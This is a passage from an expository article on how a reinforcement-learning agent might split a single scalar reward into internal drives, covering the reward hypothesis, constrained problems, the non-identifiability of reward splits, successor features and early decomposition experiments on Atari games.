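# How an agent might split one reward signal into several drives of its own

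## What internal reward components are and why the question arose

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many trials, its behaviour shifts towards whatever brings more reward. The reward is usually a single number per step, even when the people who chose it had several goals, such as making a delivery robot fast and keeping it clear of pedestrians.

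An agent in that position might work back from the single number to separate rewards of its own, one for speed and one for safety, and learn from those. Two papers from 2021 bear on whether this is likely or useful. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed that maximising one reward could account for intelligence in general. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that designers should give agents several rewards explicitly, and they also considered agents that come up with several rewards unaided. A toy problem covers the basic concepts needed to follow the exchange.

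### A forager at a junction

A simulated forager stands at a junction with two routes to the same food. The short route takes two steps, the first onto a hot tile, and the long route takes four steps over cool floor. The designer gives the forager +10 when it reaches the food, −3 when it steps on the hot tile, and 0 otherwise. These numbers are the external reward, which is the single number the agent receives from the designer or the environment at each step. The forager isn't told that the −3 is for heat, and has only its record of where it was at the time to work that out.

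The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. There are really only two policies here, and comparing them requires some exchange rate between reward now and reward later. That rate is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The value function then gives, for each state and under a given policy, the expected discounted sum of the rewards to come:

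value = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, the short route is worth −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6.0 and the long one 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the best policy takes the long route. With γ at 0.7 and the same rewards, the values are 4.0 and 3.43, so the best policy takes the short route over the hot tile.

### Splitting by kind and splitting over time

Someone who knows how the designer set the rewards can split them into a food reward (+10 at the food, 0 elsewhere) and a heat reward (−3 on the tile, 0 elsewhere). Each is a reward component, and writing the external reward as a sum of components is called reward decomposition. A component tied to one lasting concern of the agent, such as food or burns, is a drive. Each component has its own value function, and for a fixed policy these values add up to the value of the external reward. At γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 9.0 in food and −3.0 in heat, while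 the long route is worth 7.29 in food and 0 in heat. The short route is better for food and the long route is better for heat, so the agent also needs arbitration, a rule that turns the preferences of several drives into one action. The simplest such rule is to add the values, which reproduces the original choice.

Splitting a reward over time is a different operation. On the long route, the whole +10 arrives at the fourth step, although the agent earned it by turning at the junction. A learning method could move some of the reward back to that turn. The feedback would then come sooner, but it would still be a single number that combines food and heat.

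Ordinary agents already do something close to this. Once the forager has found the food a few times, its value estimate rises as soon as it gets near, and the learning algorithm uses that rise as a signal before any reward arrives. When Silver and colleagues ask whether a single reward gives an agent too little to learn from, they note that learned value estimates supply "rich secondary signals". So if an internal signal speeds up learning, that may only show that feedback came earlier, not that the agent has separated one concern from another.

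### Three things that share a name

People who speak of an agent's "internal rewards" can mean any of three things, and the evidence for each looks different.

The term "internal reward components" may mean components that sum to the external reward, like food and heat above. This is the strictest meaning, and anyone can check whether components meet it by adding them up and comparing the total with the external reward.

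Internal reward components may mean rewards that the agent computes for itself and that its training adds to the external reward or uses in its place. For example, a forager might earn an extra 0.5 for entering a cell it has never visited. Adding up these internal rewards does not give the external reward. The most common kind of internal reward comes from reward shaping, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as supplementing the task reward with an auxiliary signal that gives extra guidance during training. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024), the shaped reward is α·(r + f), where r is the original reward, f is the added term and α is a scale. Developers tune α and f to get agents that do well on a separate task objective, so a good internal reward can look quite unlike that objective.

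Finally, they may mean motivations that form inside a trained network that has no reward module. Suppose the hot tile glows red, and after long training the forager avoids everything red, even cold lamps. Nothing in its program computes a "heat reward", yet it behaves as if avoiding heat, or redness, were a goal in its own right. Silver and colleagues describe something similar when they write that an animal whose overall reward is hunger or reproduction may need to achieve many subgoals, such as foraging, fighting or fleeing. They also concede that behaviour that maximises one reward may often look the same as behaviour that pursues several separate goals, so watching a trained agent may not show which it is doing.

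### The case for one reward

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton all worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, when they published their hypothesis. It holds that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. Their example is a squirrel that acts to minimise hunger. To do that in a real wood, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals about the hiding places. This simple goal requires many abilities because the environment is complex. They also argue that a designer who wants several things at once can use a single number to represent a weighted combination of objectives. The forager's +10 and −3 are such a combination.

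Their best argument, to my reader's eye as much as to theirs, would be the one about integration.

If designers train each ability on a separate objective, they must then combine the abilities, and nobody has a general method for that. An agent whose abilities all serve the same reward learns to combine them during training. Silver and colleagues illustrate this with the board game Go. Earlier programmers had worked on openings, shape, tactics and endgames separately and had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned all of these together from a reward that was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

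The example is weaker evidence about drives than it seems. Go has one objective, and Vamplew and colleagues grant that a single reward may suit a game like that. AlphaZero learned to balance influence against territory, but both serve winning, so they are abilities or at most subgoals. Its designers had not put separate wishes for them into the reward. The example therefore doesn't show whether an agent could recover several wishes from a weighted sum.

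Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee of how fast such agents learn, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. In a footnote, they add that an agent's internal reward may differ from the design goal as long as it serves that goal. Their thesis therefore leaves room for an agent to use one or several internal rewards to maximise the single reward that defines its goal.

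### The case for several, and a concession

Peter Vamplew of Federation University Australia and his eleven co-authors want designers to use a vector reward, a list of numbers with one entry for each objective. They argue that a weighted sum rules out some trade-offs and that animals plainly have more than one drive. They also argue that a vector reward makes an agent more flexible. A weighted sum fixes the weights in advance, whereas an agent that learns about each objective separately can adjust when priorities change. Suppose the forager's designer decides that burns matter only half as much as before. A forager that has stored separate food and heat values for both routes can recompute at once, getting 9.0 − 1.5 = 7.5 for the short route and 7.29 for the long one, and switch to the short route without any new trials. A forager that has stored only the totals has to learn again from new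 rewards.

In the fifth section of their paper, they consider the obvious objection that an agent with a single external reward might develop several rewards internally. They acknowledge that evolution selected for reproduction and produced animals with internal reward signals for other things, and that artificial agents could "conceivably" construct such signals too. They add that this could help when the external reward is rare, because an agent that has learned which events tend to precede it could reward itself for those events and get feedback sooner. Their example is a taste sensor for some nutrient, which rewards an animal as it eats, long before its body benefits.

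Taste is a good example, but it combines the two kinds of splitting. Its signal arrives early and is specific to one nutrient. An agent could have a signal that arrives early without being specific in this way.

### What multi-objectivisation adds

As evidence of the benefit, Vamplew and colleagues point to multi-objectivisation, which means turning a problem with one objective into a problem with several to make it easier to solve. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the term to include both decomposing the objective and adding new ones, so the term covers the first two meanings of internal reward set out above. Vamplew and colleagues cite, among other works, *Multi-objectivization and ensembles of shapings in reinforcement learning* (Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2017), which draws on ensemble methods, where several decision makers learn the same task and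 the system pools their choices.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Combining Multiple Correlated Reward and Shaping Signals by Measuring Confidence*, Brys, Nowé and colleagues (2014) made several copies of the external reward and added a different hint to each. The hints were potential-based, which means that each hint gives every state a score Φ, and a step from state s to state s′ earns the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole episode these bonuses cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state (provided Φ is zero at the end), so they can change how quickly an agent finds the best policy but not which policy is best.

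The agent learned value estimates for every copy in parallel. Before each move, it used a statistical test on the spread of the estimates to find the copy that most reliably separated good actions from bad ones in the current state, and it acted on that copy alone. In one test problem, two predators chased prey on a 20-by-20 grid. They earned 1 when either caught the prey and 0 otherwise. One hint favoured moving closer to the prey, another approaching it from opposite sides, and a third keeping the predators apart. The table gives the number of steps to a capture at the end of 1,000 practice episodes, averaged over 1,000 runs, with the hints rescaled to a similar size and with them left raw.

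| Hints used | Rescaled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 117 | 117 |
| Proximity | 90 | 452 |
| Opposite sides | 110 | 111 |
| Separation | 102 | 1,257 |
| All, in one weighted sum | 94 | 103 |
| All, chosen state by state | 88 | 88 |

Choosing state by state gave the fastest captures, and it also coped with badly scaled hints that ruined learning when the predators used them singly. The choices made sense, too: the predators relied on proximity at long range and on encirclement close in. But the proximity hint alone, once rescaled, had already brought the figure down from 117 to 90. Most of the final gain came from one well-chosen hint, with the clever selection adding a little on top and a good deal of robustness. (The selection did also speed up learning in the early episodes.)

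The more serious limitation here is that people wrote all three hints. The agent worked out when to trust each signal, but not what the signals should be. The copies also do not sum to the external reward, because each contains all of it plus a hint. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques* (2020) includes the criticism that the theory behind this line of work does not make clear how to split a problem into several. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that extra signals help, but it provides no evidence that an agent can find them for itself.

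### Two objections to leaving it to the agent

Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent might split one reward into several, but they give two reasons not to rely on it. First, the agent would have to modify its own internal structure. An agent built to learn one value estimate has no place to store a second, and ordinary learning algorithms adjust numbers inside a fixed program without adding parts to it. Second, even an agent that somehow developed several rewards would still need a way to decide between them.

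The strength of this point depends on what the designer is willing to supply. A designer can build a network with four empty reward outputs, require that they sum to the external reward, and let training fill them in. The agent then modifies nothing, though the designer has given it much of the structure. The modification can also happen outside the agent, in an outer loop, which is a slower search that adjusts the internal reward according to how well the resulting agent performs. Vamplew and colleagues cite work of this kind, including a 2010 paper by Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg that Silver and colleagues also cite. Motivations that form in a network without a reward module need no new structure, only the changes in connection strengths that all training produces. *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, a short restatement by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023), leaves out the point about self-modification,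 perhaps only for lack of space.

The other objection, which remains in both versions, is that designers can usually write down several rewards more easily than they can devise one number that captures everything. This seems right wherever a designer has a list. Someone who wants a self-driving car to be quick, economical and harmless already knows the components, and it would be unreasonable to add them up, discard them and hope that the car's software recovers them. Explicit components also help afterwards, because an overseer can trace a bad decision to the trade-off behind it.

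But the comparison is between two tasks for the designer, writing a reward vector and writing a good scalar reward. It leaves open how hard it would be for the agent to split the reward. It also assumes that the designer can list the vector's components. Silver and colleagues point out that reward can come from human feedback, such as a thumbs-up, and that this suits goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" sort. A person who presses thumbs-down may be reacting to rudeness, error or length, and may not be able to say which. The designer then has no vector to write down, and a split that the agent derives may be the only one available.

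### Premises that evidence could test

Neither paper reports an experiment on self-derived rewards, but much of what divides them is open to one.

Both the hope and the worry apply only if the agent's experience contains enough information to separate the components. The forager's does, because food and heat affect its reward at different steps. If the food always lay on the hot tile, the forager would receive +7 there, and nothing in its experience would distinguish 10 − 3 from a plain 7. How often realistic tasks allow this separation is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one.

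The predator experiment is not a strict enough test of the claimed benefit. To show the benefit, an agent that devises its own components should outperform an otherwise identical agent that has an ordinary value function and the same amount of practice, because a value function already supplies early feedback. This experiment would also help assess the objection about structure if the experimenters reported exactly what they had built in, including the number of components, the rule for combining them, and any outer loop.

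An agent could score well even if its components did not match the designer's objectives, the separate goals that the external reward was meant to combine. For example, the forager might split its reward into "left turns" and "right turns" and collect just as much food, but have no drive that its designer would recognise. To test for a match, experimenters need tasks in which they know the true components and the agent does not.

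Motivations without a reward module require a further test that separates concerns that always occurred together in training. For example, an experimenter could cool the tile but leave it glowing red, then see which way the forager turns.

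## What a single reward number can express and what it leaves undetermined

The forager's designer combined two goals into one reward, +10 for food and −3 for the hot tile. Some goals can't be expressed as a single reward, so an agent that maximises the reward perfectly will still miss what the designer wanted. Even when they can, many different pairs of components add up to the same total, so you can't tell from the total which pair the designer had in mind. Both problems are mathematical, and small examples can show them.

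### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

The reward hypothesis, in Richard Sutton's standard wording, is that anything people mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold.

They start from preferences and derive rewards from them. A history is a sequence of observations and actions, and a lottery assigns probabilities to histories. A goal, on their account, is a ranking of lotteries. A reward that depends only on the latest step can reproduce the ranking exactly when it satisfies five axioms:

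- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the goal ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good. Having no view is not allowed.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss for apple or chocolate to a coin toss for banana or chocolate.
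- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two lotteries multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They already guarantee a utility u, a number for each history such that better lotteries have higher expected utility. A designer could turn u into a reward by paying the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step raised the utility of its history so far. But that payment may depend on everything that has happened. The fifth axiom makes the reward Markov, which means that it depends only on the most recent step, and it gives the formula

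u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

This is the discounted sum from the forager at the junction, except that the discount may vary from step to step. The reward r is then unique apart from its units. So the axioms determine the total but not how it splits.

The theorem also covers a designer who ranks histories that the agent can't fully observe. The designer then has to supply the reward from outside, and the agent may be unable to compute the total reward from its own observations, let alone the parts.

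### A forager on a risk budget

Each day, the forager can either forage, which yields 10 units of food at a risk of 0.2, or rest, which yields no food at no risk. The designer wants as much food as possible with an expected daily risk of at most 0.1. Researchers call a problem of this form, with one quantity to maximise and limits on the others, a constrained Markov decision process.

A forager that goes out with probability p each day expects 10p units of food and a risk of 0.2p. The risk budget of 0.1 limits p to 0.5, so the best plan is to forage half the time, for an expected 5 units of food a day.

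The obvious way to get this from a single reward is to subtract a fixed penalty, λ, for each unit of risk. Foraging then gives a reward of 10 − 0.2λ, and resting gives 0. The table shows the expected daily reward of three plans.

| Price of risk | Forage every day | Forage half the time | Never forage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The middle plan's reward is always the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both. The best the designer can do is set the penalty at exactly 50, where all three plans tie. An agent could then forage every day and still maximize its reward, while running twice the permitted risk.

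In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Csaba Szepesvári works through a problem with the same structure and compares it to rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy does equally well on average, so knowing the opponent's strategy gives a player no reason to randomise too. Similarly, knowing the right weight to put on the constraint gives the forager no reason to mix. He concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems that really contain such constraints.

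A cleverer formula wouldn't help, because the goal itself breaks two of the axioms. One is independence, which says that mixing two options equally with a third must not reverse their ranking. The designer ranks resting above foraging every day, because daily foraging is over budget. But when each is mixed half and half with resting, the ranking reverses, since the first is still only resting, with no food, while the second becomes the best plan of all.

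Continuity also fails, because no mixture of the best plan and daily foraging ranks equal to resting. The best plan ranks above resting and daily foraging ranks below it, but mixing even a little daily foraging into the best plan puts it over budget and therefore below resting. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate both failures in a small example. Since every expected utility obeys independence, no reward ranks these plans as the designer does, even one that depends on the whole history.

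It seems too quick to call a designer with such preferences irrational. For example, the manager of a thousand delivery robots has good reason for a goal of this kind if their licence caps the fleet's average accident rate.

### How many goals fall outside

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that if a single Markov reward ranks policies the same way as a rule for trading off several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express rules that no weighted sum can reproduce, such as maximising whichever reward is lowest, satisfying one reward completely before considering the next, or the forager's rule of meeting a limit and then maximising something else. (There are trivial exceptions, such as a limit that every policy already meets.) The theorem is related to John Harsanyi's 1955 result in welfare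 economics, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from a few conditions on group preferences.

Whether a reward can express a goal depends on what "express" means. Skalse and Abate require the reward to put all policies in the right order, including the bad ones. They chose this strict standard because training in a complex world rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the mediocre policies correctly. That reason is fair, but a designer often still has a usable reward for a goal that fails the standard. Skalse and Abate note that a suitable reward always exists if the designer only needs one particular policy to come out best, and that policy is deterministic and has no memory. This guarantee does not cover the forager, because its best plan is not deterministic.

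Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step, also can't express some other goals, such as caution about risk. Suppose a designer prefers a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. An agent that maximizes expected reward takes the gamble, which averages 5.5. Economists model caution by applying a curve to the total, such as a square root, which gives 2.24 for the sure thing and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no second Markov reward has a total that equals the curved total of the first in every conceivable history. The only changes to the total that a second reward can reproduce are rescaling it and shifting it by a constant.

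Later in their paper, Skalse and Abate consider goals about what remains possible, such as "always be able to return to the start". They show that although some ordinary reward captures such a goal in any one environment, no ordinary reward captures it in every environment unless the goal doesn't actually depend on what is possible. The designer would have to list by hand the states from which the agent can return, and the list would be wrong if a door closed and cut off the way back from one of them. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) identifies another class of goals that no fixed reward captures, those that are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state. This class includes constrained problems and learning to imitate an expert.

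Abel, Dabney and colleagues showed in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that a Markov reward cannot express every task. In one example, an agent moves between two states and has two actions. The designer accepts any policy that takes a different action in each state and rejects the two policies that repeat one action everywhere. Any single reward that makes both accepted policies optimal also makes the rejected ones optimal. Miura (2023) returns to this example in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, which considers whether a list of rewards does better than a single one.

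Miura's solution uses two reward components. The first gives +1 whenever the agent takes action two, and its total must be at least 2. The second gives −1 for the same action, and its total must be at least −8. With a discount factor of 0.9, both accepted policies meet these minimums. Always taking action two gives totals of 10 and −10, which misses the second minimum, and never taking it gives 0 for both, which is too low for the first.

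Two components succeed where one fails, but the second is the first with its sign reversed. The agent has one quantity to keep between a floor and a ceiling, so it would be odd to say it has two concerns. The components in the general theorem don't have to match separate concerns either. Miura proves that components with thresholds can mark out any set of acceptable deterministic policies, as long as no rejected policy behaves identically to an accepted one. The proof allows up to one component for each rejected policy, which in a large environment is an enormous number of components with no particular meaning. Bowling and colleagues add that the extra expressive power always requires breaking at least one axiom. So the result supports using vector rewards, but it is poor evidence that goals divide naturally into drives.

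### Drives as limits

Some animal drives resemble a floor and a ceiling. An animal needs its temperature within a range, for example, and gains nothing by pushing it ever higher. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) build an argument on this in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They accept that having several drives is compatible with the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine hunger, thirst and cold into one number. If the weights change with circumstances, the designer can make the circumstances part of the state. But they argue that a drive is a criterion to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise, because physiological variables have lethal limits. On their account, an animal that gathers food within a survival budget faces a constrained problem, where the best policy may be to forage half the time, and no scalar reward maximised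 in expectation can represent that.

They also reject completeness, because evolution produces organisms in different niches that nobody can rank against each other. This seems the weaker half of their case, since the reward hypothesis concerns choices that one agent faces, and a grasshopper never has to choose between being a grasshopper and being grass.

The argument from limits is better, but it conflates two kinds of limit. A lethal temperature limits the animal's actual body at every moment, whereas the constrained problem limits an average over possible futures. An ordinary reward can handle limits on actual states fairly well if the state includes body temperature and leaving the safe range carries a very large penalty. (An infinite penalty would break continuity, but a large finite one produces nearly the same behaviour.) The half-time forager shows that a scalar reward fails for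 limits on averages, but it isn't obvious that a body's limits work that way.

Enlarging the state can help even with averages. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) let the penalty for risk vary and include its current size in what the agent observes. The penalty rises after a period when risk is over the limit and falls after a period when it is under.

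Suppose the forager's penalty rate starts at 45 per unit of risk. Foraging earns 10 − 9 = 1, so the forager goes out. It takes a risk of 0.2, which is 0.1 over budget, so the rule raises the rate by 10, to 55. Foraging would now earn 10 − 11 = −1, so the forager rests. That day is 0.1 under budget, and the rate drops back to 45. The forager goes out every other day, as the designer wanted, without ever choosing at random, because it always takes the action that earns more at the current rate.

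Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under fairly standard conditions, behaviour of this kind meets every limit in the long run and gets close to the best possible reward. The policy never settles and keeps swinging between extremes. Szepesvári had described these swings as a reason why slow updates to the penalty weight fail to find the optimal policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues agree that no single penalty weight gives the right policy, and they keep changing the weight for as long as the agent acts.

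A recent version does without the changing price. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add to the state a running total z of how far the agent has gone over its limit. The reward at each step becomes

r + Φ(z before the step) − Φ(z after the step)

where Φ is zero while the agent is within its limit and rises as it goes further over, gently at first, in proportion to the square of the excess, and then along a steeper straight line. This is close in form to the hints in the predator experiment, which cancelled out over an episode. Here the cancellation leaves a final charge, so the agent's total is its ordinary reward minus Φ of the overspending at the end. The reward function never changes, and this matters for learning because a moving price keeps altering the values that the agent is trying to estimate. Yu and colleagues prove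 that, over T steps, both the lost reward and the total overspending grow roughly as √T, so that each becomes negligible per step.

This reply slightly changes the goal, replacing a limit on expected risk with a penalty for the excess that actually occurs. A utility over histories can represent such a penalty, so the reply doesn't refute the axioms. The change hardly matters for a choice repeated every day, but when a choice is made only once, there is no past excess to guide the decision and the original difficulty remains.

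The reply also depends on the agent having a reading of risk separate from its reading of food, which it needs to keep a running total of risk. Yu and colleagues assume that the agent knows both functions, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give it each reward separately. An agent that received only the combined number could not keep the total unless it had already worked out which part of the number was risk. Enlarging the state therefore lets a single reward express the problem, but the method still requires risk to be separated from food beforehand.

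### Many splits fit one total

Can the agent recover the split from the total? Suppose the external reward is r = r₁ + r₂, and let g be any function of the state and action. Then

(r₁ + g) + (r₂ − g) = r

so the altered components fit every reward the agent has received, and every reward it will ever receive, as well as the true ones do. In a world with 1,000 combinations of state and action, g consists of 1,000 numbers that the agent may choose freely. More data of the same kind doesn't help.

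The forager at the junction shows when this matters. On the hot tile, its true reward components are 0 for food and −3 for heat. One alternative split assigns −3 to "food" and 0 to "heat", and another assigns 5 to "food" and −8 to "heat". The table gives the value of the short route under each split, with γ at 0.9. The long route avoids the tile and is worth 7.29 in every column.

| Split on the hot tile (food, heat) | Both components | Heat at half weight | Food alone |
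|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −3 (true) | 6.0 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| −3, 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| +5, −8 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |

While the forager weights the components equally, the splits are interchangeable, and it takes the long route. Once the designer halves the weight on burns, a forager with the true split switches to the short route, but one with everything in "food" still takes the long route. A forager with the third split also switches to the short route, but for the wrong reason. It overvalues the hot tile so much that it would walk on it even if a cool path were just as short.

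In general, if the agent weights its components by w₁ and w₂, it ends up maximising

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + (w₁ − w₂)·g

The error is zero for every g only when the weights are equal. It also appears when the agent pursues one component alone or acts on its most urgent drive, because in both cases it uses the components separately. Vamplew and colleagues recommended separate rewards because they let an agent adapt quickly when priorities change, which is exactly when a wrong split does damage.

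Some choices of g are harmless. Research on the partial identifiability of rewards examines which rewards are indistinguishable given a certain kind of evidence, usually behaviour from which an observer tries to infer an agent's reward. Skalse and Abate list changes that preserve the ranking of policies: multiplying the reward by a positive number, adding a potential-based term, and moving reward between possible next states while keeping the expected amount the same. If g is potential-based, the forager can reweight its components without harm. If g moves reward between next states, it is safe only while the probabilities of reaching those states do not change.

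Unlike the outside observer, an agent that receives its reward directly doesn't have to infer the total. But knowing the total more accurately doesn't help it work out the parts.

### When the crowd moves

The splits considered so far all add up to the correct total reward in every situation. In practice, the agent sees only the situations that occur in training, and there may be several ways to extend the total to other situations.

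Suppose a delivery robot can reach a door by a fast corridor or a slow route. The corridor is crowded throughout training, and the robot bumps into someone every time it goes that way. With no discounting, it earns 10 for the delivery and loses 5 for the collision, for a total of 5. The slow route is empty, so the robot earns 10 there. It soon learns to take the slow route.

The agent might explain the −5 with either of two components. "Avoid collisions" subtracts 5 for hitting a person, and "avoid the corridor" subtracts 5 for entering the corridor. Both fit the training data perfectly, but they favor different routes once the crowd moves to the slow route.

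| Component | Corridor, in training | Slow route, in training | Corridor, after the move | Slow route, after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Avoid the corridor | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

A robot with the first component switches to the empty corridor, while one with the second keeps to the slow route, expects a reward of 10, and drives into the crowd. The robot could also divide the penalty of 5 in any other way, such as 2 for the corridor and 3 for the collision, but it will make the right choice only if it assigns more than half of the penalty to the collision.

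Acting on the total gives no protection now, because the robot's estimate of the total is wrong in the new situation. A vector reward from the designer wouldn't help much either. Suppose the designer sends a separate "safety" signal, which is −5 on every trip through the corridor. The robot can then tell that the −5 belongs to safety and not to speed, but not whether safety concerns people or corridors. Supplying the components, as Vamplew and colleagues propose, therefore removes the freedom to choose g but leaves open what each component refers to in the world.

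In this example, a single training trip through an empty corridor would have revealed the true cause, since the robot would have earned 10 under one cause and 5 under the other. Rewards that continued after the crowd moved would also correct a mistake, but only after a few collisions. But in larger worlds, the designer may not know which combinations are missing from training. Experiments are needed to find out how often real networks learn the wrong cause.

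### What several tasks settle

More variety in the reward can narrow the choice of split within the situations the agent has seen. For example, the designer could give the forager several tasks in the same world, each with different weights on food and burns.

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto et al., 2016) presents a way for an agent to reuse what it learned on one task when the reward changes. The reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, φ. All tasks share the same features, but each task has its own weights, w. The agent learns a policy's successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. Multiplying these totals by a task's weights and adding the results gives the policy's value on that task.

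The forager's features could be food eaten and burns suffered. At γ = 0.9, the successor features for food and burns are 0.9 and 1 on the short route, and 0.729 and 0 on the long route. Weights of 10 for food and −3 for burns give the earlier values of 6.0 for the short route and 7.29 for the long one. If the weights change, the agent can calculate the new values by multiplying the same successor features by the new weights and adding the results.

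To see how far several tasks determine the features, put the rewards in a table R with a row for each situation and a column for each task. Let F be the table of features in each situation, and W the table of weights in each task. Then R = FW. But for any invertible matrix A,

R = FW = (FA)(A⁻¹W)

so mixed features FA with adjusted weights A⁻¹W fit just as well. Take a first task with weights of 10 for food and −3 for burns, and a second with weights of 4 and −6. The rewards on the hot tile are −3 and −6, and the rewards at the food are 10 and 4. Now replace the features by "food plus burns" and "food minus burns". With weights of 3.5 and 6.5 on the first task, the tile earns 3.5 − 6.5 = −3 and the food earns 3.5 + 6.5 = 10. Weights of −1 and 5 reproduce the second task in the same way.

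This is still a big improvement on a single task. When two tasks weigh two components in different proportions, each true component has to be a combination of the two reward columns the agent has seen. Only the four numbers in A remain free, however many situations the world has. A second task that just doubled every weight of the first would add nothing. With enough tasks, the agent can also find out how many components there are, because further columns of R are combinations of the earlier ones.

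Whether the leftover mixing does harm depends on what the agent needs the components for. It's harmless for transfer, because any new combination of food and burns is also a combination of the mixed features, and the agent can fit the new weights from a few rewards. Barreto and colleagues wanted transfer, so they didn't need to undo the mixing.

The mixing is a serious problem for anyone who wants to adjust one concern. Suppose the designer treats "food minus burns" as the burn component and halves its weight on the first task, from 6.5 to 3.25. The hot tile now earns 0.25 and the food 6.75, so the forager is no longer averse to burns and values food about a third less.

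The weighted sum is also an assumption. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the method treats the reward as exactly equal to this sum, which requires features rich enough to represent the reward. A separate feature for every state-action pair always meets this requirement, but then each weight is just the reward for one pair, and the features don't correspond to concerns.

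With fewer features, some rewards fit badly. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) gives the example of a reward that peaks when a feature takes a preferred value and falls off on both sides. A drive to keep something at a set point, such as body temperature, fits this description fairly well. A designer could add distance from the set point as a new feature, but would need to know the set point beforehand.

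Several tasks amount to several reward functions, and the agent has to know when it has moved from one task to another. Ordinary training on a fixed sum of objectives provides neither multiple reward functions nor task changes the agent can detect, although a reward whose weights visibly changed from time to time could serve the same purpose.

### Sparsity and outside knowledge

To remove the remaining mixing, the agent needs a reason to prefer some features over others. One candidate is sparsity, the assumption that most situations involve only a few concerns. The forager's true features are (0, 1) on the tile and (1, 0) at the food, each with a zero, while the mixed features, (1, −1) and (1, 1), have none. An agent that looks for features with as many zeros as possible will therefore find food and burns, though their labels, scale and sign remain arbitrary.

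Sparsity works here because the forager never burns itself and eats at the same moment. It fails for concerns that are active all the time. A vehicle uses time and energy on every step, and a sparse description might replace these with "uphill" and "downhill", which are zero more often but match neither of the designer's objectives. Assuming sparsity can be reasonable in many environments, but the rewards alone can't confirm the assumption.

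Research on disentanglement faces the same problem. It aims to train a network to represent separate causes of variation in its data, such as an object's shape and colour, in separate variables. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no method can do this from unlabelled data without assumptions about the data or the model, because variables that thoroughly mix these causes can generate exactly the same data. Their proof allows nonlinear mixing, so an agent with several tasks and a truly linear reward has an easier problem, but it still needs something besides the data to choose among the remaining ways to split the reward.

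Outside knowledge can help determine how to split the reward. If the forager has a temperature sensor in its foot, and the designer makes the heat component depend only on that sensor, the component can't include any of the reward for food. A few labels, such as a note that this −3 was for a burn, would also identify which component is which. In both cases, the designer supplies part of the answer. The same is true of algorithms that arrive at one split because they have a preference of this kind built in.

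## Experiments that split a game score into components

In 2019 and 2020, researchers built several agents that receive only a total reward and learn to divide it. Earlier agents, such as the Hybrid Reward Architecture, relied on components that people had written by hand. Most of the tests used Atari 2600 games, because many of them award points for more than one thing. In *Seaquest*, for example, the player steers a submarine and scores points for shooting sharks and for rescuing divers. The agent gets the screen image and the points, but the experimenters also know the rules, so they can check whether the agent's components correspond to sharks and divers.

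Many splits fit the same total, so each method has a built-in preference for some of them. The papers all call the resulting components "meaningful", but the meaning of that word varies with the method's preference.

### Components that an agent can collect separately

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, used a network that takes the current state s and outputs n numbers, F₁(s) to Fₙ(s), where the experimenters choose n. A softmax function turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and each component receives its share of the external reward:

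Rᵢ(s) = R(s) · exp(Fᵢ(s)) / (exp(F₁(s)) + … + exp(Fₙ(s)))

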